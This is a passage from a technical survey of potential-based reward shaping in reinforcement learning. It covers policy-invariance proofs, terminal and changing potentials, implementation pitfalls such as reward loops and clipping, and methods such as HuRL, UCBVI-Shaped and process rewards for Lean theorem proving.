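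The table also keeps each cell separate. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) reports that shared parameters in a neural network can degrade a policy trained without a mask.

Finally, these calculations leave out the work of giving the advice. Whoever writes the mask has to know beforehand that left is wrong in every cell. The potential requires an estimate of the distance to the exit from each cell, although when γ is 1, the estimates only have to rank neighbouring cells correctly to draw the agent the right way. A live overseer can start with less knowledge because they judge only the moves the agent proposes, but they have to be present to judge them. Abel and colleagues suggest storing each blocked move so that a program can take over once the agent has tried every forbidden action, but the corridor agent has tried only half of them when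 it first reaches the exit.

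## Building a shaping reward that leaves the goal unchanged

Suppose a teacher gives an agent a bonus of 0.1 for every step towards the goal and no penalty for a step away. An agent that steps forward and back forever collects the bonus on every second move, for a discounted total of 0.1 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 0.1/(1 − γ²), or about 5.0 when γ is 0.99. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the best policy is to walk up to the cell beside the goal and turn back, because pacing back and forth from there earns almost 5, while finishing earns only 1.1.

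Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They used Sarsa to teach an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a target. When they rewarded the agent for riding towards the target but did not penalize it for riding away, it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on part of each lap.

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues reproduced the fault in a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in the corner opposite the goal and received a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Over 100 episodes it got worse at reaching the goal, because it found a loop that kept giving it the bonus and followed that loop more and more often.

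### Why potentials cancel out

The cure is to charge for going back, but discounting makes the exact charge matter. If a step forward earns 0.1 and a step back costs 0.1, each cost comes one move after the bonus and counts for slightly less. Pacing forever is then still worth about 0.05. Potential-based shaping corrects for this by multiplying the potential of the next state by γ. Over an episode of three steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

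[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards over T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, leaving γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, the first term goes to zero as long as the potentials are bounded, so the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. This holds for every possible path, so it also holds on average when actions have random results.

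The shaped value of an action is therefore Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, subtracting it changes neither the ranking of the actions nor the best policies. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

If two neighbouring cells have potentials of 0.5 and 0.6 and γ = 0.99, stepping from the first to the second gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.094, and stepping back gives 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.105. An agent that starts in the first cell and moves back and forth between them forever receives a discounted total of −0.5 in shaping rewards. If it walks to the goal instead, and the goal has zero potential, it receives the same shaping total plus the goal's own reward.

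A loop can earn shaping reward under the theorem, so Bahrpeyma points out that "loops earn nothing", as people sometimes summarise it, is too strong. The corridor agent, for example, earned +1 every time it bumped against the wall. Bumping forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, but the shaping rewards on the way to the exit are also worth 100, and the exit adds the task's reward. The best policy had not changed, and the agent got stuck because its estimates were wrong.

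### Why no other form is always safe

The 1999 paper also proves the converse, that an added reward which is not a difference of potentials changes the best policy for some set of transitions and some task reward. Apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, adding a difference of potentials is therefore the only safe change for a designer who knows neither the transitions nor the task reward.

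This is because any other added reward can add up to different totals along two routes between the same states. Suppose its total is 0.3 higher on the upper route than on the lower one. If the task's own reward is 0.2 higher on the lower route, the agent will now take the upper one.

A designer who does know the task can sometimes use other bonuses. If there is only one exit, adding 0.5 to the reward for reaching it keeps the shortest route the best. The cart-pole task, in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole on it, is less clear. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried a bonus for moving the cart in the direction the pole leans. A reward loop does little harm here, since the task is to keep going for as long as possible. But the agent gets no bonus when the pole is perfectly upright, so holding it still is no longer the best policy.

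Giving a bonus only once prevents loops, but the bonus can still change the agent's best route. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 and is 10 moves away, and a key that the agent does not need gives a one-time bonus of 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the goal is worth 0.99⁹, or 0.91. A 20-move route that picks up the key on the fifth move is worth 0.19 + 0.83 = 1.02, so the agent takes the detour. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) discuss reward code written by language models. They consider bonuses on every step more dangerous than one-time bonuses, because bonuses on every step can reward the agent for putting off finishing.

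### The potential where an episode ends

When an episode ends, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) is not automatically zero. Suppose an agent is one move from each of two exits, with rewards of 1 and 0.8. The teacher sets Φ to 0.5 at the second exit and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.99, entering the second exit gives a total reward of 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 1.3, so the agent chooses the worse exit.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a more extreme example. One exit has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Shaping makes the exit with no reward the better choice at any γ above about 0.1. Grześ solves this by extending the rule for the corridor's exit, so that the potential must be zero in every state where an episode stops. An agent that has moved from a potential of 0 to 0.9 then loses the 0.9 on its last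 step.

Grześ earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, but later showed that this only moves the problem back one state. If the cell before the second exit has a potential of 0.5, the agent collects 0.5 on entering that cell, and no later step subtracts it.

The rule also applies to time limits, which are easy to overlook. If an episode stops after 200 steps, the agent's final state needs a potential of zero in that episode, even though the same state keeps its usual potential in others. If the code sets the potential to zero only at the goal, the agent keeps the potential of whatever state it is in when time runs out. With several agents, the same mistake can create a new Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone.

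Once the potential at the end of the episode is fixed, the designer can choose any potentials for the other states. The 1999 paper gives methods for building them from distances and from subgoals. A distance potential might be minus the estimated number of moves left, and a subgoal potential might rise by a fixed amount when the agent picks up a key and again when it opens a door. For the subgoal potential, the state has to record whether the agent holds the key. The ideal potential is the optimal value function. As the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* show, the optimal shaped value is then zero in every state, so the best action in each state has a Q-value of 0 and every worse action has a negative one.

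A designer can also learn a potential from data. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, show pairs of images to a model that handles both images and text, and ask which shows a state closer to the goal. They train a network on the answers, squash its output to between 0 and 0.9, and set the potential of terminal states to zero. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the shaped reward for the final step is always at least 0.1. The theorem does not require this ceiling, but with a potential of 5 next to the goal, the shaped reward for the final step would be 1 − 5 = −4, and an agent whose estimates start at zero would at first learn to avoid that step.

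### Potentials that change during training

A teacher may want to revise a potential during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if the extra reward for a step is γΦₖ₊₁(next state) − Φₖ(current state), where k counts the steps. The agent gains a state's potential on arrival and loses the same value on departure, so the terms still cancel even if the potential later changes. Terminal potentials must stay at zero, and in tasks without an end the potentials must stay within fixed bounds.

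The pairing is easy to get wrong when fading out a potential. Suppose state A has a potential of 0, state B has a potential of 1, and the teacher halves the weight of the shaping after every step, with γ set to 1 for simplicity. If the code computes the usual difference and multiplies it by the current weight, the agent earns 1 by moving from A to B and loses only 0.5 by moving back, so it gains 0.5 on the round trip. As Bahrpeyma explains, the weight has to go inside each potential, before taking the difference. The agent then earns 0.5 by moving to B, using the new weight, and loses 0.5 by moving back. It is simpler to change the weight only between episodes, since each episode then has one fixed potential.

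Bahrpeyma also limits what the 2012 theorem covers. If the potential depends only on time, or on a running record such as how often the agent has visited each state, the guarantee holds once the state includes that time or record. If the potential depends on the agent's value estimates, the guarantee applies to a much larger decision problem whose state includes everything the agent has learned, and it does not automatically carry over to the original task.

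Some useful bonuses, such as one for reaching unfamiliar states, aren't potentials. Forbes and colleagues published three corrections for such bonuses in 2024 and 2025, which Bahrpeyma compares. The first recasts the bonus as a potential and subtracts its expected total on the last step of the episode. The second lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus, as long as all of them have been subtracted by the end. The amount subtracted has to grow with the delay to offset discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 that is subtracted 10 steps later requires a deduction of 0.1/0.99¹⁰, or about 0.111. This rule would also fix the bonus for steps towards the goal, because the deductions would eventually cancel the bonuses from every lap of the loop.

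The third correction also works in tasks that never end. It uses the agent's own value estimates to adjust each bonus just enough to keep an action that is worse for the task from looking best. On Montezuma's Revenge, it kept the benefit of the novelty bonus, while the earlier corrections did no better than no bonus. However, the guarantee relies on training settling on a stable policy, and inaccurate value estimates make the correction less accurate.

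Exact guarantees that the goal stays unchanged are still uncommon among methods that revise an added reward during training. Six of the 21 methods in Bahrpeyma's selection have one, and none of those six adjusts the added reward based on how well the agent is doing at the task. A designer could in principle do both by adjusting the potential based on the agent's performance and keeping the reward formula fixed, as long as the potentials are paired correctly.

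### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora proved that shaping is equivalent to a choice of initial Q-values by comparing two learners with the same experience. One starts with a table of zeros and receives shaping rewards. The other starts with Φ(s) in every entry for state s and receives only the task's reward. On a step from the cell with potential 0.5 to the cell with potential 0.6, with no task reward, the first learner's error is the shaping reward, 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.094. The second learner's error is also 0.094, because the discounted value of the next state is 0.99 × 0.6 and its current estimate is 0.5.

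Both learners therefore make the same correction and, by induction, do so at every step, so their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Greedy, ε-greedy and softmax choices depend only on the differences between action values, so the two learners behave identically. The result extends to Sarsa and related methods.

A potential is thus a prior, a starting guess that experience gradually overrides. This is why the misleading potential in the corridor could delay the agent for so long without changing the best policy. A designer should err toward high starting values, because low ones risk the exponentially long search mentioned earlier. Wiewiora notes that values above the true ones let an agent find the goal in polynomial time when moves have predictable results. Other factors also affect how much experience a good potential saves in practice.

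For an agent that stores its values in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values directly. This also avoids the problem at the end of an episode, because a terminal state has no actions and its value is fixed at zero. However, it requires access to the agent's internals, while a shaping reward has the same effect without that access. Neural networks have no such table and the proof does not cover them, but a shaping reward may still be the more practical way to give them the same knowledge.

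### Advice about actions

People often know which action to take without being able to say how promising a state is. In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to state-action pairs, so the extra reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. The terms cancel as before, but they now leave −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions in the same state.

The effect can be the opposite of what the teacher wants. Suppose the true values are 0.9 for right and 0.8 for left, and the teacher correctly recommends right by giving it a potential of 0.5. The agent then learns shaped values of 0.4 for right and 0.8 for left, so a greedy agent goes left. To act correctly, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses an action. A protocol program cannot do this for the agent, so this form of advice isn't agent-agnostic, even though it is given as a reward.

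Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that the shaping reward can also cancel out when the agent should follow the same recommendation twice in a row. If a teacher recommends the same action in two neighbouring states and gives it a potential of 1 in both, the agent receives a shaping reward of 1 − 1 = 0 for moving from one to the other, assuming no discounting.

One method aims to let teachers specify any bonus B(s, a) directly and still keep the guarantee that the goal is unchanged. The agent learns a second table of values, Φ, using −B as its reward, and uses Φ as a changing potential. Once the table is accurate, Φ(s, a) equals −B(s, a) plus the discounted Φ of the next state-action pair, on average. Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = B(s, a), also on average, so the agent receives the teacher's bonus in what looks like a potential-based form.

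In the 20 by 20 grid, the bonus that trapped the other agent now sped up learning. In cart-pole, the method learned to balance the pole reliably after 30 episodes and beat four alternatives. The table Φ started at zero, so according to the published proof, nothing had to be added back when choosing an action.

But the claim for this method was too strong. If the agent receives B on average, it is maximising the task's reward plus B, and the converse theorem shows that this cannot leave the goal unchanged for every B. The error is in the term left over after cancelling, because an agent choosing an action late in training faces the current value of Φ(s, a), which is no longer zero. Success over 100 episodes with helpful advice could not reveal this error. This is the method that failed Behboudian and colleagues' test with a "bad expert".

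Adding the current Φ(s, a) back when the agent chooses an action fixes this by restoring the original Q-values, but it also cancels the advice. Behboudian and colleagues found that much of the method's benefit was lost as a result.

In their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, the agent learns its Q-values from the task's reward only. It adds the advice when it chooses an action, and gradually reduces the weight of the advice to zero. For example, if left is worth 0.9, right is worth 0.8, and mistaken advice adds 0.5 times its weight to right, the agent goes right until the weight falls below 0.2, then goes left. Under the method's conditions, the agent ends up with an optimal policy even if the advice is bad, but it can follow that advice for a long time first. The method also needs access to how the agent chooses actions, so it is more like a mask than a shaping reward.

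### What goes wrong in practice

A common mistake is to leave out the discount and use the plain difference Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) as the shaping reward. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the goal has a potential of 0, and the agent is in a neighboring cell with a potential of 5. Finishing earns 1 − 5 = −4, while standing still earns 0, so the agent never finishes. With a discount of 0.99 included, standing still earns −0.05 per step, for a discounted total of −5. Finishing still earns −4, so it is better by 1, the same margin as without shaping.

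Many agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they learn from repeatedly. If the potential changes, the shaping rewards in the buffer become out of date. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating them. It is a mistake to update only one of the two potentials in each reward. Suppose the potentials of two neighbouring cells double from 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 1.0, and ignore discounting. If the code uses the new potential for the cell the agent enters and the old one for the cell it leaves, the shaping reward is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the step forward and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the step back. The agent can then collect 0.9 each time it steps forward and back.

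The sound way is to recompute both halves of each stored shaping reward with the current potential. Müller and Kudenko do this every time they retrain their potential, and cite the 2012 theorem in support. Bahrpeyma objects that the theorem covers rewards in the order the agent received them, not rewards recalculated later. But if both halves use the current potential, each version of the potential is a valid fixed one, and all versions share the same best policies. It is still unclear whether a neural network learns reliably while its targets keep changing. Storing the original potentials with each step does not resolve this, because the buffer then mixes rewards from many versions of the potential. Bahrpeyma suggests changing the potential only at set intervals and emptying the buffer each time, but found no controlled study comparing the options.

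Reward normalisation can also stop the shaping rewards from cancelling. Dividing every reward by the same positive number is harmless, but many implementations divide by a running estimate of how much the rewards vary, so the same difference in potential gives a larger shaping reward at some times than at others. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 is worse. An agent can earn +1 for each of three steps that raise the potential, then return to the start in a single step that should give −3 but gives only −1 after clipping, for a net gain of 2 on every loop. Normalising the task's reward first and adding the shaping reward afterwards preserves the differences in potential.

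Bonuses that are not potential-based need to fade to zero before training ends, or the agent may finish with the best policy for the wrong task. The agent then needs enough further training to unlearn any habits the bonuses created. A correct potential-based bonus can stay in place throughout training.

Summing the shaping rewards that reach the learner in each episode, discounted from the start, directly tests for most of these faults. Because the terms cancel, the total should be −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent did, as long as the potential is fixed. A missing discount, a non-zero potential at the end of the episode, clipping or a half-updated buffer will all make the total vary with the agent's path.

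Learning curves are less precise, and they help only if the designer plots the task's reward separately from the shaped reward. With a correct potential and a fixed start state, the two discounted returns differ by a constant and so rise and fall together. The faults should produce roughly these patterns:

| Fault | Shaped return | Task return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward loop | Rises | Stays near zero or falls, and episodes run to the time limit |
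| Non-zero potential at an exit | Rises, then levels off | Levels off below the best score, although the agent reaches an exit as often as expected |
| Outdated rewards in the buffer | Unsteady after each change to the potential | Dips after the same changes |
| Running normalisation | Drifts as the scale changes | Stalls or slips without any change in the task |
| Policy that depends on a fading bonus | Falls as the bonus fades | Falls as the bonus fades |
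| Correct formula, misleading potential | Stays flat | Stays flat |

Wang and colleagues automate the check for the first pattern. Their program raises a warning when the average shaped return is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds in fewer than 20 per cent of episodes. They treat the warning as a rule of thumb because it gives false alarms in some environments. They switch it off for tasks such as running, which have no clear success to count.

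## When a shaping reward saves experience

Policy invariance guarantees only that the best policies stay the same. A potential of zero in every state satisfies the theorem but saves no experience, and the same is true of the corridor potential that drew the agent to the wrong end. There are several partial explanations for why a good potential helps, based on how soon useful feedback arrives, how far ahead the agent plans and how many states it searches.

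### How soon useful feedback arrives

*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) defines a task's reward horizon as roughly the number of decisions an agent makes before it gets accurate feedback on the first one. More exactly, the horizon is H if an agent that looks only H steps ahead can pick the best first action, with a small chance of error, in every state the optimal policy can reach. The noise in the returns must also stay within a fixed multiple of the gap between the best plan and the alternatives.

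The 20-step combination lock has a reward horizon of 20, because only the last step gives a reward. Suppose a teacher gives its 20 states potentials of 0.04, 0.08 and so on up to 0.80, with γ = 1. A correct action now gives an immediate reward of at least 0.04, and a wrong one ends the episode with a reward of minus the current state's potential, so the horizon drops to 1. A greedy Q-learner whose table starts at zero learns which action to prefer in a state after one try there. Its first choice is wrong in 10 of the 20 states on average, so it opens the lock in about the 11th episode. Random choices would need about a million episodes.

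Laud and DeJong prove a general bound on the experience needed by a simple algorithm that tries every plan within the horizon. The bound grows exponentially with the horizon and less than quadratically with the number of states in the "critical region", essentially those the optimal policy visits. It does not depend on the total number of states. With four moves and predictable results, the algorithm has to compare about 67 million plans in each state when the horizon is 13, but only 64 when it is 3.

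This bound can far exceed what an ordinary learner needs. The unguided corridor has a horizon of 100 and therefore 2¹⁰⁰ plans, yet the agent gets out after 10,100 choices. Laud and DeJong tested Q-learning only briefly. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, added experiments on a grid with random moves and on two-legged walking. In both, the agent learned faster when the horizon was shorter.

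The condition on noise also matters to a designer. Suppose the returns of two plans each have a standard deviation of 1. If their averages differ by 0.5, the agent must try each plan about 22 times to pick the better one with 95 per cent confidence. If they differ by 0.1, it must try each about 541 times. In a noisy task, small shaping rewards may therefore arrive early and still give the agent little information about which plan is better.

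Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, recommend rewards that make the best action's value clearly higher than the others and that shorten the horizon. Potential-based shaping can help only with the horizon, because it doesn't change the gaps between the values of a state's actions.

### How far ahead the agent plans

A shaped reward may make a short view sufficient, but the learning algorithm still takes the long one. With γ = 0.99, rewards up to about 100 steps ahead matter to it, even if the potential is so good that looking one step ahead would do. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore lower the agent's discount as well. Given a guess h(s) at the best achievable value of each state, their method, HuRL, uses

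reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(next state), discount: λγ

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the agent judges each action by its immediate reward and the guess for the next state. With λ = 0.95, the discount falls from 0.99 to about 0.94, and the planning horizon from 100 steps to about 17.

With a shorter horizon, the agent needs less experience but depends more on the guess h. If h is wrong by at most ε, apart from a constant offset, the loss of return is at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, this bound is about 35ε for λ = 0.95 and 10,000ε for λ = 0. HuRL raises λ towards 1 during training, so the agent ends up optimising the original task.

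A useful guess can come from a poor policy. In a ten-state chain, Cheng and colleagues gave HuRL the values of a policy that moved at random, and it found the best policy at λ = 0.5. It did not when given the values of a short-sighted policy at the same λ, although that policy earned more from the start state than the random one. The random policy's values rose and fell along the chain in the same way as the best policy's.

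Experiments on simulated robots, using 30 random seeds, compared HuRL with potential-based shaping as ways to add guidance to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used deep learning algorithm. In a reaching task with a sparse reward, plain SAC and shaped SAC both performed poorly, while HuRL learned quickly. Across the experiments, SAC did worse with shaping than without it. HuRL's gain was small on one running robot, and it may have settled on a worse solution for a swimming one.

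Cheng and colleagues think shaping did poorly partly because it leaves the horizon unchanged and partly because it changes the size of the values, which SAC is sensitive to. The comparison somewhat favours HuRL, because they tuned its λ schedule for each task and guess but ran shaping with settings tuned for plain SAC. The potential in the reaching task included the distance to the target multiplied by 100, so a smaller multiplier might have done better.

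### How many states the agent searches

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed proof that advice saves experience. It starts from UCBVI, an exploration method for tasks with few enough states to list. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state and uses the counts to estimate where actions lead. It adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, computes the best policy under these optimistic estimates, and follows that policy for an episode. The agent knows the reward function from the start and has to learn only the transitions.

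The teacher supplies an estimate Ṽ(s) of the best achievable value V*(s). The estimate may be wrong, as long as

V*(s) ≤ c · Ṽ(s) in every state

for some number c of at least 1. UCBVI-Shaped, their modified method, uses the estimate in two places:

- **Bonuses.** Plain UCBVI scales the bonus for an action by the largest conceivable return, which is H when an episode has H steps and each pays at most 1. The bonus is then about H/√N after N tries. UCBVI-Shaped replaces H with roughly c times the estimate for the states the action leads to, so the bonus starts smaller and stops mattering sooner.
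- **Clipping.** Whenever the agent's learned value for a state exceeds c · Ṽ(s), the method lowers it to that cap. The cap is never below V*(s), so the agent stays optimistic.

The main example is a maze in which the agent starts in the middle and the goal is to the right. Plain UCBVI explores nearly all of the maze. With good advice, the agent can ignore the left half, because reaching it requires first taking an action that the advice rules out.

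The value of c matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal, and the best value at the start is 10. Moving one cell left lowers the value to 8, because the agent has used a step and is now one step further from the goal. Suppose the teacher's estimates are exactly right, but the agent knows only that they satisfy the condition for a given c. With c = 1.2, the cap on the cell to the left is 9.6. This is below 10, so after enough tries the agent stops going left and never sees the rest of that half. With c = 1.5, the cap is 12, which doesn't rule out going left from the start. The cap takes effect only three cells in, where the value is 4 and the cap on the next cell is 3.

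The number of tries needed to drop an action grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the margin between the best value and the cap on the action's value. With c = 1.2, the margin at the start is 0.4, and halving it would require about four times as many tries.

In simplified form, the regret over T episodes is at most on the order of

B · log(T/δ) + (regret of plain UCBVI on the remaining states)

where δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails, and B depends on the task and the quality of the advice but not on T. The first part is the cost of ruling states out. The second is the ordinary cost of learning among the states that the advice could not rule out, which grows with √T. Going from 10,000 episodes to a million multiplies √T by 10 but log T by only 1.5, so the remaining states dominate in the end. The full theorem combines the two parts less neatly, choosing the Δ that gives the lowest total.

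Discarding half the maze lowers the main term of the regret bound by only about 29 per cent, because that term grows with the square root of the number of remaining states. The smaller bonuses can lower the bound more. In a 50-step task that gives a single reward of 1, no value exceeds 1, and with c = 1.5 a factor of 50 in the bound falls to about 1.5. However, a designer who knew that returns never exceed 1 could shrink the bonuses almost as much without knowing which states are promising.

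Gupta and colleagues tested the method in an open grid, a single corridor and a double corridor with the start in the middle. They made each estimate by multiplying the true best value by a random factor, with c set to 1.5 or 1.9. The full method had the lowest regret in all three environments, usually followed by clipping alone, then scaled bonuses alone, then plain UCBVI. The gain was much larger in the double corridor, where the agent could use the estimates to rule out a whole branch, than in the single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way.

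Worse estimates did little harm in the open grid until they became very poor, but they slowed learning a lot in the corridors, which have few routes to the goal. When the agent had to find a suitable c during training, it did about as well as when it was given c in advance, except with the poorest estimates. The mazes were small and the advice was a distorted copy of the right answer, so the results confirm the mechanism but don't show how often a real teacher could supply such estimates.

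UCBVI-Shaped uses Ṽ to shrink the agent's bonuses and cap its learned values, rather than adding Ṽ to the reward. A protocol program cannot make these changes. Adding a potential to the reward does neither, so the regret bound does not carry over to ordinary reward shaping. Part of the method's gain comes from discarding states, which carries a risk closer to that of a mask. If c · Ṽ is below the true value somewhere on the best route, the agent may discard that route.

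### Adding a constant to the potential

In the theory of HuRL, adding the same constant to every guess changes nothing. For a Q-learner that receives shaping rewards, a constant can decide whether it learns at all. If the agent stays where it is, its shaping reward is

γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γ)Φ(s)

With γ = 0.95, the shaping reward for standing still is −0.04 in a state with a potential of 0.8 and +0.04 in a state with a potential of −0.8. A negative potential rewards the agent for doing nothing, which is why the corridor agent with γ = 0.99 kept bumping into the wall.

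Müller and Kudenko turn this into a design rule. When a Q-learner first tries an action in unfamiliar territory, its estimate rises if the total reward for the step exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀, where Q₀ is the table's starting value, and falls if the reward is lower. Standing still should not raise the estimate, so

step reward − (1 − γ)Φ(s) ≤ (1 − γ)Q₀

If Q₀ and the step reward are both zero, this rule means no potential should be negative. To correct a potential that breaks the rule, the designer can add b/(γ − 1) to it in every nonterminal state, which adds b to the reward for every step that does not end the episode. The best choice is b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − step reward.

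Terminal states must keep a potential of zero, so shifting the other potentials can penalize the step into a terminal state. In the corridor with γ = 0.99, adding 100 to each nonterminal potential makes them run from 0 in cell 0 to 99 in cell 99. Bumping into the wall now correctly earns nothing, but the final step earns 1 − 99 = −98, so the agent avoids the exit after reaching it once. Dividing the shifted potentials by 100 raises the reward for the final step to 0.01. Every other step right then earns a small positive reward, every step left earns a negative one, and the agent again gets out after 200 choices on average.

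Even with an ideal potential, the constant chosen for the starting values matters. Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learner the optimal value function as its potential in a 25-by-25 grid. The learner did not converge within 100,000 steps when its values started at 1 or −1, but it learned quickly when they started at or very close to zero.

In a grid with a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and a value table initialized to zero, the rule gives a shift of −20. The agent then earns a bonus of about 20 wherever an episode ends, even if it ends because of the time limit. Some runs found the goal very quickly. Other runs kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time, and did not converge within the training budget.

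Müller and Kudenko also tested the rule on a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. They ran training ten times per setting. In Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and each step gives a reward of −1. They used the car's speed as the potential, which is imperfect advice because the car has to slow down to change direction. Of the shifts they tried, only b = 0 and b = 1 led the agent to solve the task reliably. The best policies came from b = 1, the value the rule predicts. In cart-pole, where each step gives a reward of 1, the agent learned faster and reached a better policy with shaping than without it when b was at or below zero. With any b above zero, its performance stayed close to zero.

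A constant cannot fix every wrong signal. If γ = 0.99 and the potential rises from 0.800 to 0.805, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.805 − 0.800, or about −0.003, so the agent loses reward for a small improvement. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by replacing the potential with 32 raised to the power of the original potential. With the right constant, any rise in the original potential of more than about 0.003 then earns a positive reward, whatever the current level.

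### Potentials taken from the agent's own estimates

A designer with no knowledge of the task can still build a potential from what the agent has learned so far. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set Φ(s) to the agent's current highest Q-value in state s, multiplied by a number η that the designer chooses. They added this shaping reward to DQN and trained the agent on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps each, with five random seeds and six positive values of η.

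With the best η for each game, the score rose by more than 10 per cent in 21 games, more than doubling in five of them, and fell in six. Across the games, the median score rose from 45 to 60 per cent of human level, and η = 2 worked best overall. The game-by-game figures overstate the benefit, because the best of six noisy averages will often beat a single baseline by chance.

Their convergence proof does not cover these runs. It requires η to be below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), about 0.005 when γ = 0.99, but the smallest positive value they tried on Atari was 0.5. Such a potential changes whenever the estimates do, and Bahrpeyma lists as unsolved the problem of how fast guidance can change before it destabilises the learner.

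The reason the method helps is also unclear, since the potential contains only what the agent has already learned. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that, for a simpler learner, the method amounts to dividing the rewards by 1 + η and multiplying the learning rate by the same number, which would triple the learning rate at η = 2. They kept DQN's nominal learning rate the same for every η, so some of the gain may come from larger updates, which a designer could get without shaping.

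Finding a good η also uses experience, which a fair account of the savings has to include. Testing seven settings, including no shaping, with five seeds of 10 million steps each takes 350 million steps per game. Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues raise the same objection to potential-based shaping in general in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, because testing potentials and tuning their scale both take extra samples.

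### Scoring the steps of a proof

In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) measured the effect of extra rewards on language models. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A proof consists of commands called tactics, and Lean identifies which tactics contain errors. The usual reward is 1 if the whole proof passes and 0 if it fails. Kim and Yun added a score for each tactic. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the rest score −0.1.

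They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 examples, with four attempts at each theorem. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved within 64 attempts:

| Model and test | Before this training | Whole-proof reward | Whole-proof reward and tactic scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
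| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

With the same amount of training data, the tactic scores improved three of the four results by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. The standard deviations were up to 0.8 points, so the smaller gains could be noise. Tactic scores without the whole-proof reward left STP-Lean at 56.8 per cent on MiniF2F, almost exactly its starting score.

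Kim and Yun relate their scores to potential-based shaping but decline to claim that the scores preserve the best policy. They compute the potential backwards from each finished proof, so the same opening tactics can have different potentials in different proofs. The scores for a successful five-tactic proof add up to 5, while those for a five-tactic proof that fails at the third tactic add up to −0.4. With a true potential and γ = 1, the two totals would be equal because both proofs start from the same theorem.

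### Where shaping helps little

Shaping helps little when the task's own reward is already dense. Müller and Kudenko found that in cart-pole the sign of the shift mattered but its exact size made little difference, which they attribute to the agent already learning well without shaping. Similarly, a bonus for each step to the right would be redundant in a corridor task that already rewarded each such step.

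A potential also has to vary where the agent has decisions to make. Suppose the corridor potential is the same in cells 0 to 49 and rises by 1 per cell after that, with γ = 1. The agent wanders through the flat half and needs 2,650 choices on average to get out of the corridor, compared with 200 for the full potential. Kim and Yun describe a similar gap in their tactic scores. On a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, their model substituted nine pairs of numbers into an equation and then called a tactic that could not handle what remained. Only that last tactic got the lower score. The substitutions were valid steps in a hopeless strategy, but their scores were no different from those of steps that made progress.

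Finally, shaping can direct exploration only if the agent's choices depend on its value estimates. An agent that acts at random needs about a million episodes to open the 20-step lock, even with the potential that lets a greedy agent open it in 11 episodes. This matters early in training, when many deep learning agents explore almost entirely at random. Müller and Kudenko's DQN agents began with only random actions and took 10,000 steps to reduce the share of random actions to 5 per cent. Shaping rewards earned in that period can still improve the value estimates, but they have little influence on which states the agent visits until it acts at random less often.

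## Choosing which actions to forbid

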